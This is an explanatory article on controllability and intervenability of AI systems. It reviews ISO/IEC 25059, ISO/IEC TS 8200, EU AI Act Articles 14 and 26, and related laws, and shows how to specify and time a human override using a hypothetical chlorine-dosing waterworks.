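# Controllability and intervenability of AI systems: specifying, building and testing human override

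## What controllability and intervenability mean

Controllability and intervenability are quality requirements for AI systems. They concern how well a person can stop, correct, take over or steer a system while it runs. International standards define both terms, but the definitions overlap a good deal, which makes it harder to write a requirement or judge whether a product meets it.

In a hypothetical waterworks, an AI system controls the chlorine dose. A sensor measures the chlorine in the treated water, and the system adjusts the speed of the dosing pump to keep the reading at a target. One night, slime builds up on the sensor and makes the readings too low. The system raises the dose until the reading is back on target, so the operator's screen looks normal. She discovers the problem only when a hand-taken sample shows several times the intended amount of chlorine. She now has to stop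 the dosing and keep the water already in the storage tank from reaching the town. Her chances depend on decisions that other people made, or failed to make, months earlier: whether the pump has its own switch, whether that switch still works when the software hangs, whether she has the authority to use it, and how long the tank takes to empty.

### The definitions in ISO/IEC 25059

A quality model is a list of properties that people use to write requirements for a product and then check it. It is useful largely as a reminder. For example, a buyer going through the list may notice that the contract specifies a response time but doesn't cover recovery after a crash. The usual list for ordinary software is ISO/IEC 25010, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It divides broad characteristics, such as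 reliability and security, into sub-characteristics. ISO/IEC (2023) extended the list to AI in standard 25059. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the text unchanged a year later, as ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2024).

*Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (Natale, 2022) describes the draft extension. The draft keeps the product model's eight top-level characteristics and adds five sub-characteristics below them: functional adaptability, transparency, robustness, user controllability and intervenability. The drafters also added a note to an existing sub-characteristic, functional correctness (whether a product gives the right results with the precision needed), conceding that AI systems, particularly those that use machine learning, do not usually give correct results in all observed circumstances. This partly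 explains why two of the five additions are about stepping in, since a supplier who cannot promise correct results has to offer some way of dealing with the wrong ones.

The two definitions have the same wording in ISO/IEC's *Quality model for AI systems* (2022), which is the draft of the first edition, and in ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), the draft of the second. User controllability is the degree to which a user is able to "appropriately intervene in an AI system's functioning in a timely manner". Intervenability is the degree to which an operator can intervene "in a timely manner to prevent harm or hazard". Behind both stands a more general term from ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 vocabulary for AI. There, controllability is the property of an AI system that lets a human or another external agent intervene in its functioning. A property may simply be present or absent. The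 two terms in the quality model are degrees, so somebody can in principle measure them and set a minimum, although the definitions themselves contain no numbers. (A companion specification from ISO/IEC (2024) gives guidance on evaluating AI systems against the model.)

One definition refers to a user and the other to an operator. At the waterworks, the same woman is both. In a bank, the user of a credit-scoring system is the clerk who reads the score, while the operator is more likely somebody in the IT department who can take the model offline. Neither draft has a separate entry for "user" or "operator", and the explanatory clauses blur the distinction further. In the 2022 draft, a human or any other external agent can exercise user controllability, while in the 2025 draft "a controller" can. Since the words "user" and "operator" alone don't settle who gets the override control, a requirement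 should name the role.

The difference in purpose is larger. User controllability covers any appropriate intervention, even one that is only a convenience, such as stopping a bad translation halfway through. Intervenability covers only intervention that comes in time to prevent harm or hazard, so what counts as "timely" depends on events outside the system, such as how fast the tank drains at the waterworks. A product can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose an assistant has a prominent stop button that halts its text within a second but cannot call back a payment that has already gone out. Its user has plenty of control but little protection. The reverse is true of a factory press with only an emergency stop, since the operator cannot adjust it mid-stroke but can still stop it in time to save a hand. Intervenability therefore cannot be rated without considering how the system is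 used. ISO/IEC noted in the 2022 draft that its extent depends on the scenarios of use, and that the key to it is being able to observe the system's state and move the system from an unsafe state to a safe one. ISO/IEC also called it more fundamental than operability, the older sub-characteristic for how easy a system is to operate and control.

In Natale's table, user controllability falls under usability and intervenability under security. Security is a slightly odd heading for intervenability. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a summary from a software-architecture project, defines security in the model as protecting information and data so that people and other systems have only the access they are authorised to have. A stop switch on a chlorine pump mainly protects a town's drinking water, not data. The placement is defensible because every override is also a way into the system, so somebody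 has to decide who may use it. But the drafters may simply have had no better heading, since the eight characteristics of 2022 did not include safety.

The draft second edition makes safety a top-level characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as "fail safe" and "hazard warning", but keeps intervenability under security. Following a 2023 revision of ISO/IEC 25010, it renames usability "interaction capability" and keeps user controllability under the new name. It also adds a separate quality model for AI services, a sub-characteristic for environmental sustainability, and a handful of terms about control from the specification described below. A note about social sustainability appears under the definition of "control", evidently pasted by mistake from the entry above it.

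Voting on this draft closed on 12 March 2026. ISO had not published the second edition by June 2026, when its status page, ISO/IEC's *Quality models for AI systems*, still listed the document at the close of voting. arc42 calls the replacement an "FDIS", or final draft, which would put it one stage further on, but the ISO page does not confirm this. A European catalogue entry for the draft gives a publication date of July 2027, presumably a target. The 2023 edition is therefore the one to cite in a contract today, with little risk on these two terms because the new draft keeps their wording.

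### States, control points and transfers in ISO/IEC TS 8200

A quality model names a property but doesn't specify what a system must contain before anyone can intervene in it. The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), addresses what the system must contain. According to its drafters, ISO/IEC 25059 emphasises the interface through which a controller acts, while TS 8200 is more about the functions that make control possible.

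The basic concept is the state, a stage or phase of the system's operation that shows in its internal parameters and observable characteristics. At the waterworks, the states might be automatic dosing, dosing at a fixed rate, and pump off. ISO/IEC recommends that each state should be meaningful for the system's purpose, last long enough for tests, be observable by qualified people, and be reachable through defined operations. A state is safe if it neither involves nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. All other states are unsafe, including uncertain ones. This rule is strict but sensible, because an operator who cannot tell which state the system is in should act as if it were unsafe.

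Control points are the parts of the interface where somebody can apply a control, such as a function, a physical switch or a subsystem that receives signals. The span of control is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. It is easy to choose the wrong span. Suppose the operator reacts to the bad sample by lowering the chlorine target on her screen. The target field is a working control point and the system will follow the new target, but it will still rely on a false reading. The right span for this hazard is the pump switch together with the tank's outlet valve. ISO/IEC counts control as effective only if the controller uses the correct span, the side effects are acceptable and the control works as intended. Ordinary functions can serve as control points if they achieve the purpose, and many installed systems probably have no others.

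Transfer of control is the handover of control points from one controller to another. One party releases the control points (disengagement) and the other takes them over (engagement), perhaps with a confirmation. According to a note to the definition, a transfer does not entail the application of any control. When the waterworks screen changes to "manual", the operator has control of the pump, but the pump may still be running at the speed the AI system last set. A designer who treats the change to manual mode as the end of the intervention therefore underestimates how long the intervention takes.

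The cost of control comprises the resources an intervention uses, such as time, energy and material, and its effects on the surroundings. If the operator stops the chlorine pump, untreated water starts to build up behind it, and the operator may have to dump the contents of the tank. ISO/IEC treats the cost of transferring control as a separate item, which makes sense because the operator may spend twenty minutes working out what the system has been doing before making an intervention that takes a second.

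An intervention succeeds by causing a state transition. According to TS 8200, a transition begins with launching, in which the system calls functions, adjusts parameters and allocates resources. It may continue with adaptation, an unstable period in which the surroundings react and the system readjusts. TS 8200 gives the example of a vehicle that speeds up, meets more resistance and has to retune its stability program until it settles at the higher speed. An override is also a transition, so the system is not yet in the safe state when the operator presses the button and may take some time to reach it.

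Transitions can also fail. According to ISO/IEC TS 8200, configured operations such as a reset can then return the system to its original state, where it can retry or stay. This is a good default for routine mode changes but a poor one for an emergency override, because the original state is the one the operator was trying to leave. Designers should specify a different fallback for emergencies. Some side effects are irreversible, and TS 8200 singles out material processing and manufacturing as areas where this needs careful thought.

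The worst case is an out-of-control state, an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible control instructions. A broken communication link, a defect, a shortage of resources or a security problem can cause it. A train is out of control in this sense if its brakes no longer respond to the driver, but not if it fails to stop within ten metres at full speed, which is not feasible with any brake.

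### What a controllable system has to do

ISO/IEC reduces controllability to two conditions. The system must represent its state to the controller in a way that makes control possible, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions, so that its state changes.

At the waterworks, the pump switch worked all night, but the display showed a reading on target while the water was far off it. The operator found out by other means, too late to prevent the overdose in the tank. A perfect display without a working switch would have helped about as little. Neither condition compensates for the other, so a requirement should set a minimum for each, never an average of the two.

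Showing the state is the harder condition to meet for systems built on machine learning. TS 8200 acknowledges that nobody can fully determine in advance what a deep learning model may output, so unidentified states can always exist. Exposing every internal parameter does not help, because an operator could watch millions of neural network weights without learning whether to press the button. The system has to represent its state in a form that the controller can act on. The two conditions do not specify that form, so designers have to work it out for each system.

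A system can fail without becoming unsafe. TS 8200 gives the example of an AI system that assesses credit applications, wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay, and blocks the loan. The system has failed to operate as specified, but this failure has not put it in an unsafe state. No money has left the bank, and a member of staff can review the application.

The loan example may not meet this definition. A safe state must have no unwanted consequences, and an applicant who loses a house because the loan did not come through would not have wanted that. The definition leaves open whose wishes count. Elsewhere in the text, ISO/IEC describes the target states of a transition as those acceptable to stakeholders according to a set of requirements, so whoever writes the requirements has to decide. They should explicitly list the people whose losses count, because otherwise "safe" will by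 default come to mean safe for the owner.

The waterworks is the opposite case, a system that works but is unsafe. Suppose its specification was to keep the sensor reading within a tenth of the target. The system did that on the night of the slime, so it would have passed every automated test against the specification, even though the water was unfit to drink. A monitor that raises an alarm only when the AI system malfunctions would not have raised one, because the system was meeting its specification.

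A second version follows from the definitions. Suppose the sensor is clean and the dose is correct, but the link to the control room fails, so the system no longer receives instructions. The state is unsafe even though the water is fine, because loss of control alone makes it unsafe. Operators may find it hard to take such an alarm seriously while everything runs well, but by the logic of TS 8200 they should react then, before anyone needs the link.

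### Controllability and human oversight

TS 8200 defines a controller as an authorised human or another external agent, so the controller need not be a person, although the everyday sense of "controllable" suggests one. The document explicitly leaves open who or what is in charge. It also treats a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one part implements the AI and another implements the controllability. The controlling part counts as the external agent. A simple program that stops the chlorine pump whenever its speed exceeds a limit would be a controller in this sense, so a plant could be highly controllable with nobody in the building.

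Human oversight, the term most legal duties use, is the wider arrangement of people, duties and tools for monitoring an AI system and intervening in it. ISO/IEC calls controllability a technical prerequisite for human oversight, because even attentive staff cannot intervene without a means of control such as a switch. A plant that has the switch but no night shift to use it has controllability without oversight. Intervenability is broader than controllability but narrower than oversight. Its definition includes an operator and a deadline, so it depends on more than the machinery, but it does not cover rosters, training or who answers for a mistake. A supplier's claim that a product "supports human oversight" can therefore cover at most the technical prerequisite, and the buyer has to supply the rest.

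### Other uses of the two words

Three neighbouring fields use the same vocabulary for different things, and their literature turns up in any search for it.

In control theory, a linear system with state $x$, input $u$ and dynamics $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ is controllable if, for any two states, some input can take it from the first to the second in finite time. This is true exactly when the matrix $[B, AB, \ldots, A^{n-1}B]$ has rank $n$, where $n$ is the number of state variables. A related property, observability, is whether one can work out the state from the outputs. Together, the two properties resemble the two conditions of TS 8200. But the rank test is only pass or fail, the definition sets no deadline for reaching the new state, and the equations don't include a human operator or their reaction time.

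ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, comes much closer to intervenability. For each hazardous event, engineers who follow it estimate how well the driver or other people involved could avoid the harm by reacting in time, and assign a controllability class from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult to control or uncontrollable). Despite the name, a higher number means less control. The class applies to an event in a driving situation, not to the vehicle as a whole, so the same car can have both C1 and C3 ratings.

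In data protection, intervenability is a goal alongside others such as confidentiality and transparency. It means that people can have their data corrected or erased, or can object to its use, and that the organisation holding the data can comply. Speed matters less here, and the person intervenes in the processing of records about them. European data-protection law also uses "controller" differently, to mean the party that decides why and how to process personal data. At the waterworks, the company is the controller of its customer records in this sense, while the controller in the sense of TS 8200 is the woman operating the pump switch.

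## What law and standards require of an override

The European Union's AI Act, signed in June 2024, is probably the most detailed law on how people must be able to override AI systems. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as credit scoring and identifying people at a distance by their faces. An AI system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

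The chlorine system at the waterworks would probably fall under Annex III, which covers safety components in the supply of water. The provider is the firm that sold the dosing software, and the deployer is the water company. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Omnibus, excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation, and the firm might argue that its product only optimises the dose. But under the next paragraph, a system counts as a safety component if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety, as a wrong chlorine dose plainly would.

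### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 of the Act governs human oversight. Spain's supervisory agency for AI reprints it in full in a guide for companies (AESIA, 2025). Under paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including with suitable human-machine interface tools, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. An automatic speed limit on the chlorine pump therefore doesn't satisfy Article 14 on its own, even though it could count as a controller under ISO/IEC TS 8200.

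Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, both in intended use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Including fundamental rights brings in people who neither use nor own the system. In the loan example, oversight has to address the risk of discrimination against an applicant, whatever the bank thinks of the outcome. For high-risk systems in the EU, this partly settles whose losses count.

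Paragraph 3 divides responsibility for oversight measures between the provider and the deployer. The provider must build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to put in place, or do both. The measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context of use. A provider can therefore leave much of the implementation to the deployer. The dosing firm could, for instance, state in its manual that the water company must fit a separate switch to the pump. But the provider must identify the measures before it sells the system, whoever installs them.

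Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do. Three of its five points prepare for an intervention. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to spot anomalies. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a summary from a German engineering association, lists "prevention of automation bias" among the things oversight must ensure. This goes further than the legal text, which requires only awareness.

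Under point (d), the overseer must be able, in any particular situation, to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs, but their ordinary meanings differ. A bank clerk disregards a credit score if she decides without it, overrides the system's refusal if she replaces it with her own approval, and reverses the refusal if she cancels it after it has gone out. Reversal is the hardest of these to build, since someone must have designed a way to undo the output. The requirement also covers only the output, so a provider could argue that cancelling an order for more chlorine is enough, even though the chlorine is already in the tank. A deployer who also needs a way to reverse the physical effects should require it in the contract.

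Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state condition is the most important part. A switch that cuts the power to the dosing software but leaves the pump running at its last speed would stop the AI system without reaching a safe state. The phrase "similar procedure" also allows a longer sequence, such as closing the tank's outlet valve before stopping the pump, and many physical systems probably need such a sequence to halt safely.

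All five points apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces this flexibility to the policy papers that preceded the Act. The European Commission's expert group treated oversight as one safeguard among several and accepted that more intensive testing could make up for weak oversight. A 2020 White Paper then listed several possible arrangements: a person validates each output before it takes effect, reviews it afterwards, or monitors the system live with the power to disable it, or the designers build in limits at which the system hands the decision to a human. Article 14 doesn't prescribe any one of these. Griesel and Matschak point out, regarding the White Paper, that there is less leeway than there seems to be, because the rules apply only to systems that the law has already classed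 as high-risk. A provider would probably struggle to argue that having no stop function at all is "appropriate".

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Inattention by these people therefore leads to a missed match rather than a wrongful arrest. Under paragraph 4, by contrast, an output can stand until somebody intervenes, so a slow or inattentive overseer lets errors through. The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Many of the most consequential uses fall in those areas, so the rule's value depends heavily on how often legislators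 use this exception.

### The deployer's duties in Article 26

According to VDE's summary of Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, follow the instructions for use, and carry out the oversight measures that the provider has left to it. The deployer must also ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and suspend use if risks or malfunctions arise.

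Several of these duties would have mattered on the night that slime covered the sensor. The water company runs the sensor, and readings from a sensor covered in slime arguably do not represent the water. A night operator who has to phone a manager before touching the pump doesn't really have the power that Article 14 is meant to give her. Article 14 gives her the ability to stop the system, and once she knows about the overdose, Article 26 obliges her employer to suspend its use.

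The European Union's Omnibus left both articles unchanged but softened Article 4, which used to oblige providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They must now take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The competence requirement in Article 26 still applies to the people who oversee a high-risk system, so the change does not allow companies to train them less.

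### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The European Union justified the delay mainly by saying that technical standards and national authorities were late.

Older systems have much longer to comply. The Act applies to a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, a system counts as on the market from the date the first unit of its type and model went on sale. If the dosing firm sells one unit in November 2027 and another of unchanged design in 2029, the later unit is also exempt. A buyer in 2029 therefore cannot infer from the delivery date that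 the product has a stop function of the kind Article 14 describes, so it is worth asking the supplier. If a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployer must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives a deadline of 31 December 2030 for components of certain large EU-wide IT systems.

The Omnibus also allows the Commission to narrow Article 14 for some products. The Commission can limit specific requirements of the AI Act for systems where an Annex I law already provides equal or better protection, and it must adopt the acts specifying these cases by 2 August 2027. Providers of products such as medical devices therefore cannot yet be sure which law will govern their overrides.

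### How a standard makes the duty testable

Article 14 gives a test engineer few criteria to test against. She can check that a stop button exists, but the article sets no limit on how long the system may take to reach a safe state. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and the European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. When the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, products that conform to it are presumed to meet the matching legal requirements, as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026) notes. A provider may use other means, but must then show that its product meets the requirements without relying on that presumption.

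In its request for the AI Act standards, the European Commission describes them as "technology-neutral and performance-based". They should therefore specify what an override achieves and leave the design to the provider. Such a standard might require the provider to set a maximum override time for each hazard and document tests against it, without requiring a button.

The relevant draft is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). AESIA and VDE still refer to Part 1 because the original plan put human oversight there, together with logging and transparency. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026) shows that the Serbian standards institute had registered a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight by March 2026. Part 1 now covers only logging, and Part 3 only human oversight. BSI published the British draft for comment, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),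 on 30 July 2026. DIN published the German draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with a public enquiry until 7 October 2026.

Comments from this enquiry may come too late for the first edition. Normally a formal vote follows the enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional shortcut for AI standards, under which a draft that passes the enquiry needs no formal vote and the comments go into the next version. If the shortcut applies to Part 3, the first edition could keep known weaknesses for a while, although without it providers would have to wait longer for any standard.

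The table of contents published by DIN shows that the draft breaks Article 14 into smaller parts, with separate clauses for disregard, override, reverse and "safe state transition" under the functional requirements. A provider should therefore not be able to claim that a stop button alone meets them all. The measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. At the waterworks these might be a weekly check of the dosing log, an alarm that wakes the operator, and an operator who watches the screen all night.

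The part on risk management looks the most important for intervenability. It starts with identifying risk scenarios and goes on to a clause headed "Reaction timeframe". The draft covers all sectors, so it can hardly set one number of seconds for both chlorine pumps and exam grading. More likely, it requires the provider to work out a timeframe for each scenario. Another clause covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as when a system acts faster than any person can. A third covers "overload and conflict", presumably including too many alarms for one operator and overseers who disagree. On measures left to the deployer, a clause headed "Limitations on residual risk" suggests that a provider will be limited in how much risk it can pass to its customer through instructions in the manual.

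For biometric identification, the draft has clauses on technical measures to prevent the release of unreviewed matches and on keeping the reviewers independent. These are a good example of what a standard can add to Article 14, which requires two people to verify a match separately. A second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict may copy it, so a tester needs a criterion for ruling that out.

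ISO/IEC 42105 is an international guidance document on human oversight. It contains recommendations rather than requirements, so a provider cannot certify a product against it, and it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### The Spanish agency's advice

Providers who have to design an override now can use official guides, such as AESIA's guide to Article 14. AESIA wrote it with participants in Spain's regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies try out compliance. The guide is not legally binding. AESIA last revised it on 10 December 2025 and planned to update it after the Omnibus.

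AESIA's most original suggestion is a "forced error" mode. In a test environment with realistic data, the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer records whether staff catch them. In AESIA's example, the system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. The provider builds the mode, and the deployer uses it before release and again for training. AESIA wants it kept out of live operation because a planted error could lead to a real one. The mode gives companies a way to measure how well they meet the vague duty to remain aware of automation bias, although staff may well be more alert during a test than in their normal work.

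For high-risk uses, AESIA also generally recommends a "human in the loop", who validates each action before it happens, over a "human on the loop", who supervises afterwards and can reverse actions. Its reason is that harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. This recommendation goes beyond Article 14, and AESIA concedes that checking every action is often impossible when there are many of them. The insulin example avoids this difficulty because a doctor approves each dose before the patient enters it into the pump. The recommendation would be less useful to the designer of a pump that adjusted the flow by itself every few minutes, because a doctor could not approve each change in time.

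Whichever arrangement the deployer chooses, AESIA expects a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan so that the work can recover. The system should also record the action it proposed or carried out and the action the person finally took. This log is easy to keep and lets an auditor see how often people overrode the system. The guide gives much less detail on what state deactivation should leave the system in. Switching off an insulin pump may be dangerous, for example, so the designer still has to work out what the safe state is.

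### Duties that differ in kind

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, for example where the decision is necessary for a contract, but even then the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. The refused loan applicant can do this without access to any control point. She gets a human decision on her own case, and the scoring system keeps running for everybody else. In the AI Act's terms, this is closest to reversing an output.

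The Machinery Regulation, which according to IBF Solutions applies from 20 January 2027, requires mobile machines that work autonomously to have a supervisory function where relevant. This function lets a person receive information from the machine and remotely stop it, restart it or move it to a safe position. The machine must not be able to operate if the function is not active. This last rule is stricter than anything in Article 14 because it makes the loss of supervision in itself a reason to stop.

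Under the Omnibus, Article 14 of the AI Act will no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that manufacturers should then be able to avoid a separate conformity assessment under each law. The change may leave a gap in users' duties, because the EU's list of AI Act provisions that the new machinery rules must reflect includes the section containing Article 14 but not Article 26. A factory's duty to provide trained people with authority to stop the machine would then have to come mainly from workplace-safety law.

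South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies that offer "high-impact" AI to provide for human management and supervision of it, a much more general duty than the list in Article 14. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for mechanisms, and clearly assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. That wording would cover the overdose at the waterworks, because the outcome was inconsistent with the intended use even though the software met its specification.

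California's SB 1047 would have made the developer of the underlying model responsible for the override. Before training one of the largest and most expensive models, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, and of the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The argument for such a clause is that thousands of products can use the same model, so if the model itself is dangerous, it is better for one party to be able to stop it everywhere than for thousands of deployers each to have their own stop button. Opponents worried mainly about open models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anybody to download. Developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a broad shutdown duty could have discouraged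 publication. Limiting the duty to models under the developer's control met much of this objection, but it also excluded the copies that would be hardest to stop. A sudden shutdown can also do harm, for example to a hospital that relies on the model, and the bill required developers to take disruption to critical infrastructure into account.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings. The AI Act's high-risk rules are instead based on how a system is used. Which approach is better depends on where the danger comes from. If an AI system runs a chlorine pump, a shutdown at the developer's data centre would be clumsy and possibly hazardous. A developer-level shutdown looks much more sensible when the model itself is attacking other computers, because the operator of any one product may have no useful control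 point.

### Time limits and success rates

None of these instruments sets a success rate for an override, and hardly any sets a time limit. The clearest deadline is in the GDPR, under which an organisation must normally tell a person within one month what it has done about a request for human intervention. A month may be adequate for a loan decision, but the tank at the waterworks would have emptied long before then. Other texts describe the required speed without giving a figure. SB 1047 used "promptly", AESIA uses "immediate", and the Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to act as quickly as possible. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, the Korean law and the NIST framework specify neither speed nor reliability. The only number in Article 14 is the requirement that two people confirm a biometric match. The draft European standard does make the reaction timeframe a separate item.

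It would be hard to set numerical limits for overrides in a law that covers both exam grading and water treatment. But without them, a supplier can comply with the wording of most of these laws and standards and still deliver an override that is too slow, so the people who write the requirement for a particular system have to set the limits.

| Instrument | Who must act | Which intervention | Binding or voluntary | Date |
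|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider; deployer for measures left to it and for the two-person check | Disregard, override or reverse an output; stop in a safe state; two-person check of biometric matches | Binding | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Assign competent overseers; suspend use | Binding | Same as Article 14 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Mainly the provider | Disregard, override, reverse, safe state transition | Voluntary | Draft; German enquiry until 7 October 2026 |
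| AESIA's guide | Provider and deployer | Validation before each action; immediate deactivation | Voluntary | Revised 10 December 2025 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisation responsible for the decision | Human intervention in an individual case | Binding | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer | Remote stop; move to a safe position | Binding | 20 January 2027; AI requirements by 2 August 2028 |
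| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies offering high-impact AI | Human management and supervision | Binding | Since 22 January 2026 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisations that adopt it | Supersede, disengage or deactivate | Voluntary | January 2023 |
| California's SB 1047 | Developers of the largest models | Full shutdown | Never became law | Vetoed September 2024 |

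## Turning a hazard into a measurable requirement

No test result could show that a product fails the requirement "a human can stop the system", which is the obvious first draft of an override requirement. A single successful stop satisfies it, even if the operator managed it on a quiet afternoon with the developer standing next to her, or failed in nine other attempts.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the same problem with fires. Many American nuclear plants rely on staff to go to a valve or pump during a fire and operate it by hand, and the NRC has to judge whether they would do so in time. Its 2007 guide for reviewers, *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action that succeeds within the available time in one of three attempts is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can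 repeat it under somewhat varying conditions with a high success rate. In these terms, "a human can stop the system" means only that stopping it is feasible.

A testable requirement has to name the hazard, the safe state, the intervention, the person allowed to make it, the deadline and the success rate. They are best settled in that order, because the deadline can't be set until the hazard has been named.

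### From the hazard to a deadline

The hazard should be an effect in the world. At the waterworks, the hazard is water with more than a certain concentration of chlorine reaching the town. "The AI system malfunctions" would be a poor choice, because the software met its specification throughout the night of the slime.

The safe state is then "dosing pump off and tank outlet closed". The town needs water, so this state is safe only for a while, and the requirement should also include how long the plant can stay in it.

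The requirement must next specify the intervention and who may make it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that Article 14 of the AI Act does not specify who may order a halt, on what evidence or with what expertise, so the requirement has to. At the waterworks, the operator on shift could be authorised to stop the pump and close the outlet valve after a single bad sample, without phoning anyone. The evidence matters as much as the authority, because an operator who has to wait for a second sample loses time.

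Designers calculate the time to harm from the physics of the hazard and pessimistic assumptions. If overdosed water takes at least four hours to pass through the tank, even at the tank's lowest operating level, the time to harm is four hours. The deadline is the last moment at which reaching the safe state still prevents the harm. A designer who instead set the deadline at the last moment for pressing the button would count the valve's closing time twice.

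Other hazards leave much less time. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* describes an uncaged robot that has to stop before an approaching person can reach it. Machine-safety standards generally assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so if a scanner detects someone four metres away, that person can reach the robot in 2.5 seconds.

The override is fast enough if

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{engage}} + t_{\text{settle}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

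The left side is the intervention time. Detection lasts from the start of the fault until the operator has a sign of it, and decision then lasts until she has chosen what to do. Engagement is the time she needs to reach and use the control points, including any transfer of control. Settling lasts until the system is in the safe state.

If the waterworks takes a sample every eight hours, detection alone can take twice the time available. If it takes a sample every two hours instead and each test takes 15 minutes, detection takes at most 2 hours 15 minutes. Adding 20 minutes to decide, 10 to reach and operate the controls and 5 for the valve to close brings the intervention time to 2 hours 50 minutes, which leaves a margin of 70 minutes.

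Whether 70 minutes is enough depends on what can go wrong. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), a guide for reviewing plant designs, also requires the time available to exceed the time required. NRC expects a separate estimate for each part of the task, such as acknowledging an alarm or checking a valve, and an account of how travel and communication affect the total. It accepts, for example, a margin equal to the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. If the worst such error at the waterworks is closing the wrong valve and having to walk back 25 minutes later, 70 minutes is enough. NRC looks more closely at margins below 30 minutes, because small errors in the estimates could reverse the conclusion. The waterworks figures are invented, and a real plant should use measured response times.

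### Process safety time and the fault-tolerant time interval

Engineers make the same comparison in functional safety, which deals with control equipment that people's safety depends on. In the process industries, the deadline is the process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, defines it as the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act. Car makers use the fault-tolerant time interval, which ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Texas Instruments describes the two as similar in its documentation for chip users.

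Both intervals end at the hazardous event, which may come before the harm. Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* explains that a hazardous event can cause harm, and whether it does depends on who is exposed and whether they can escape. At the waterworks, the hazardous event is overdosed water leaving the tank, and the harm comes when somebody drinks it. The cautious deadline is when the water leaves the tank. The company can still warn the town not to drink it, but it should not count on that when it sets the time for the override.

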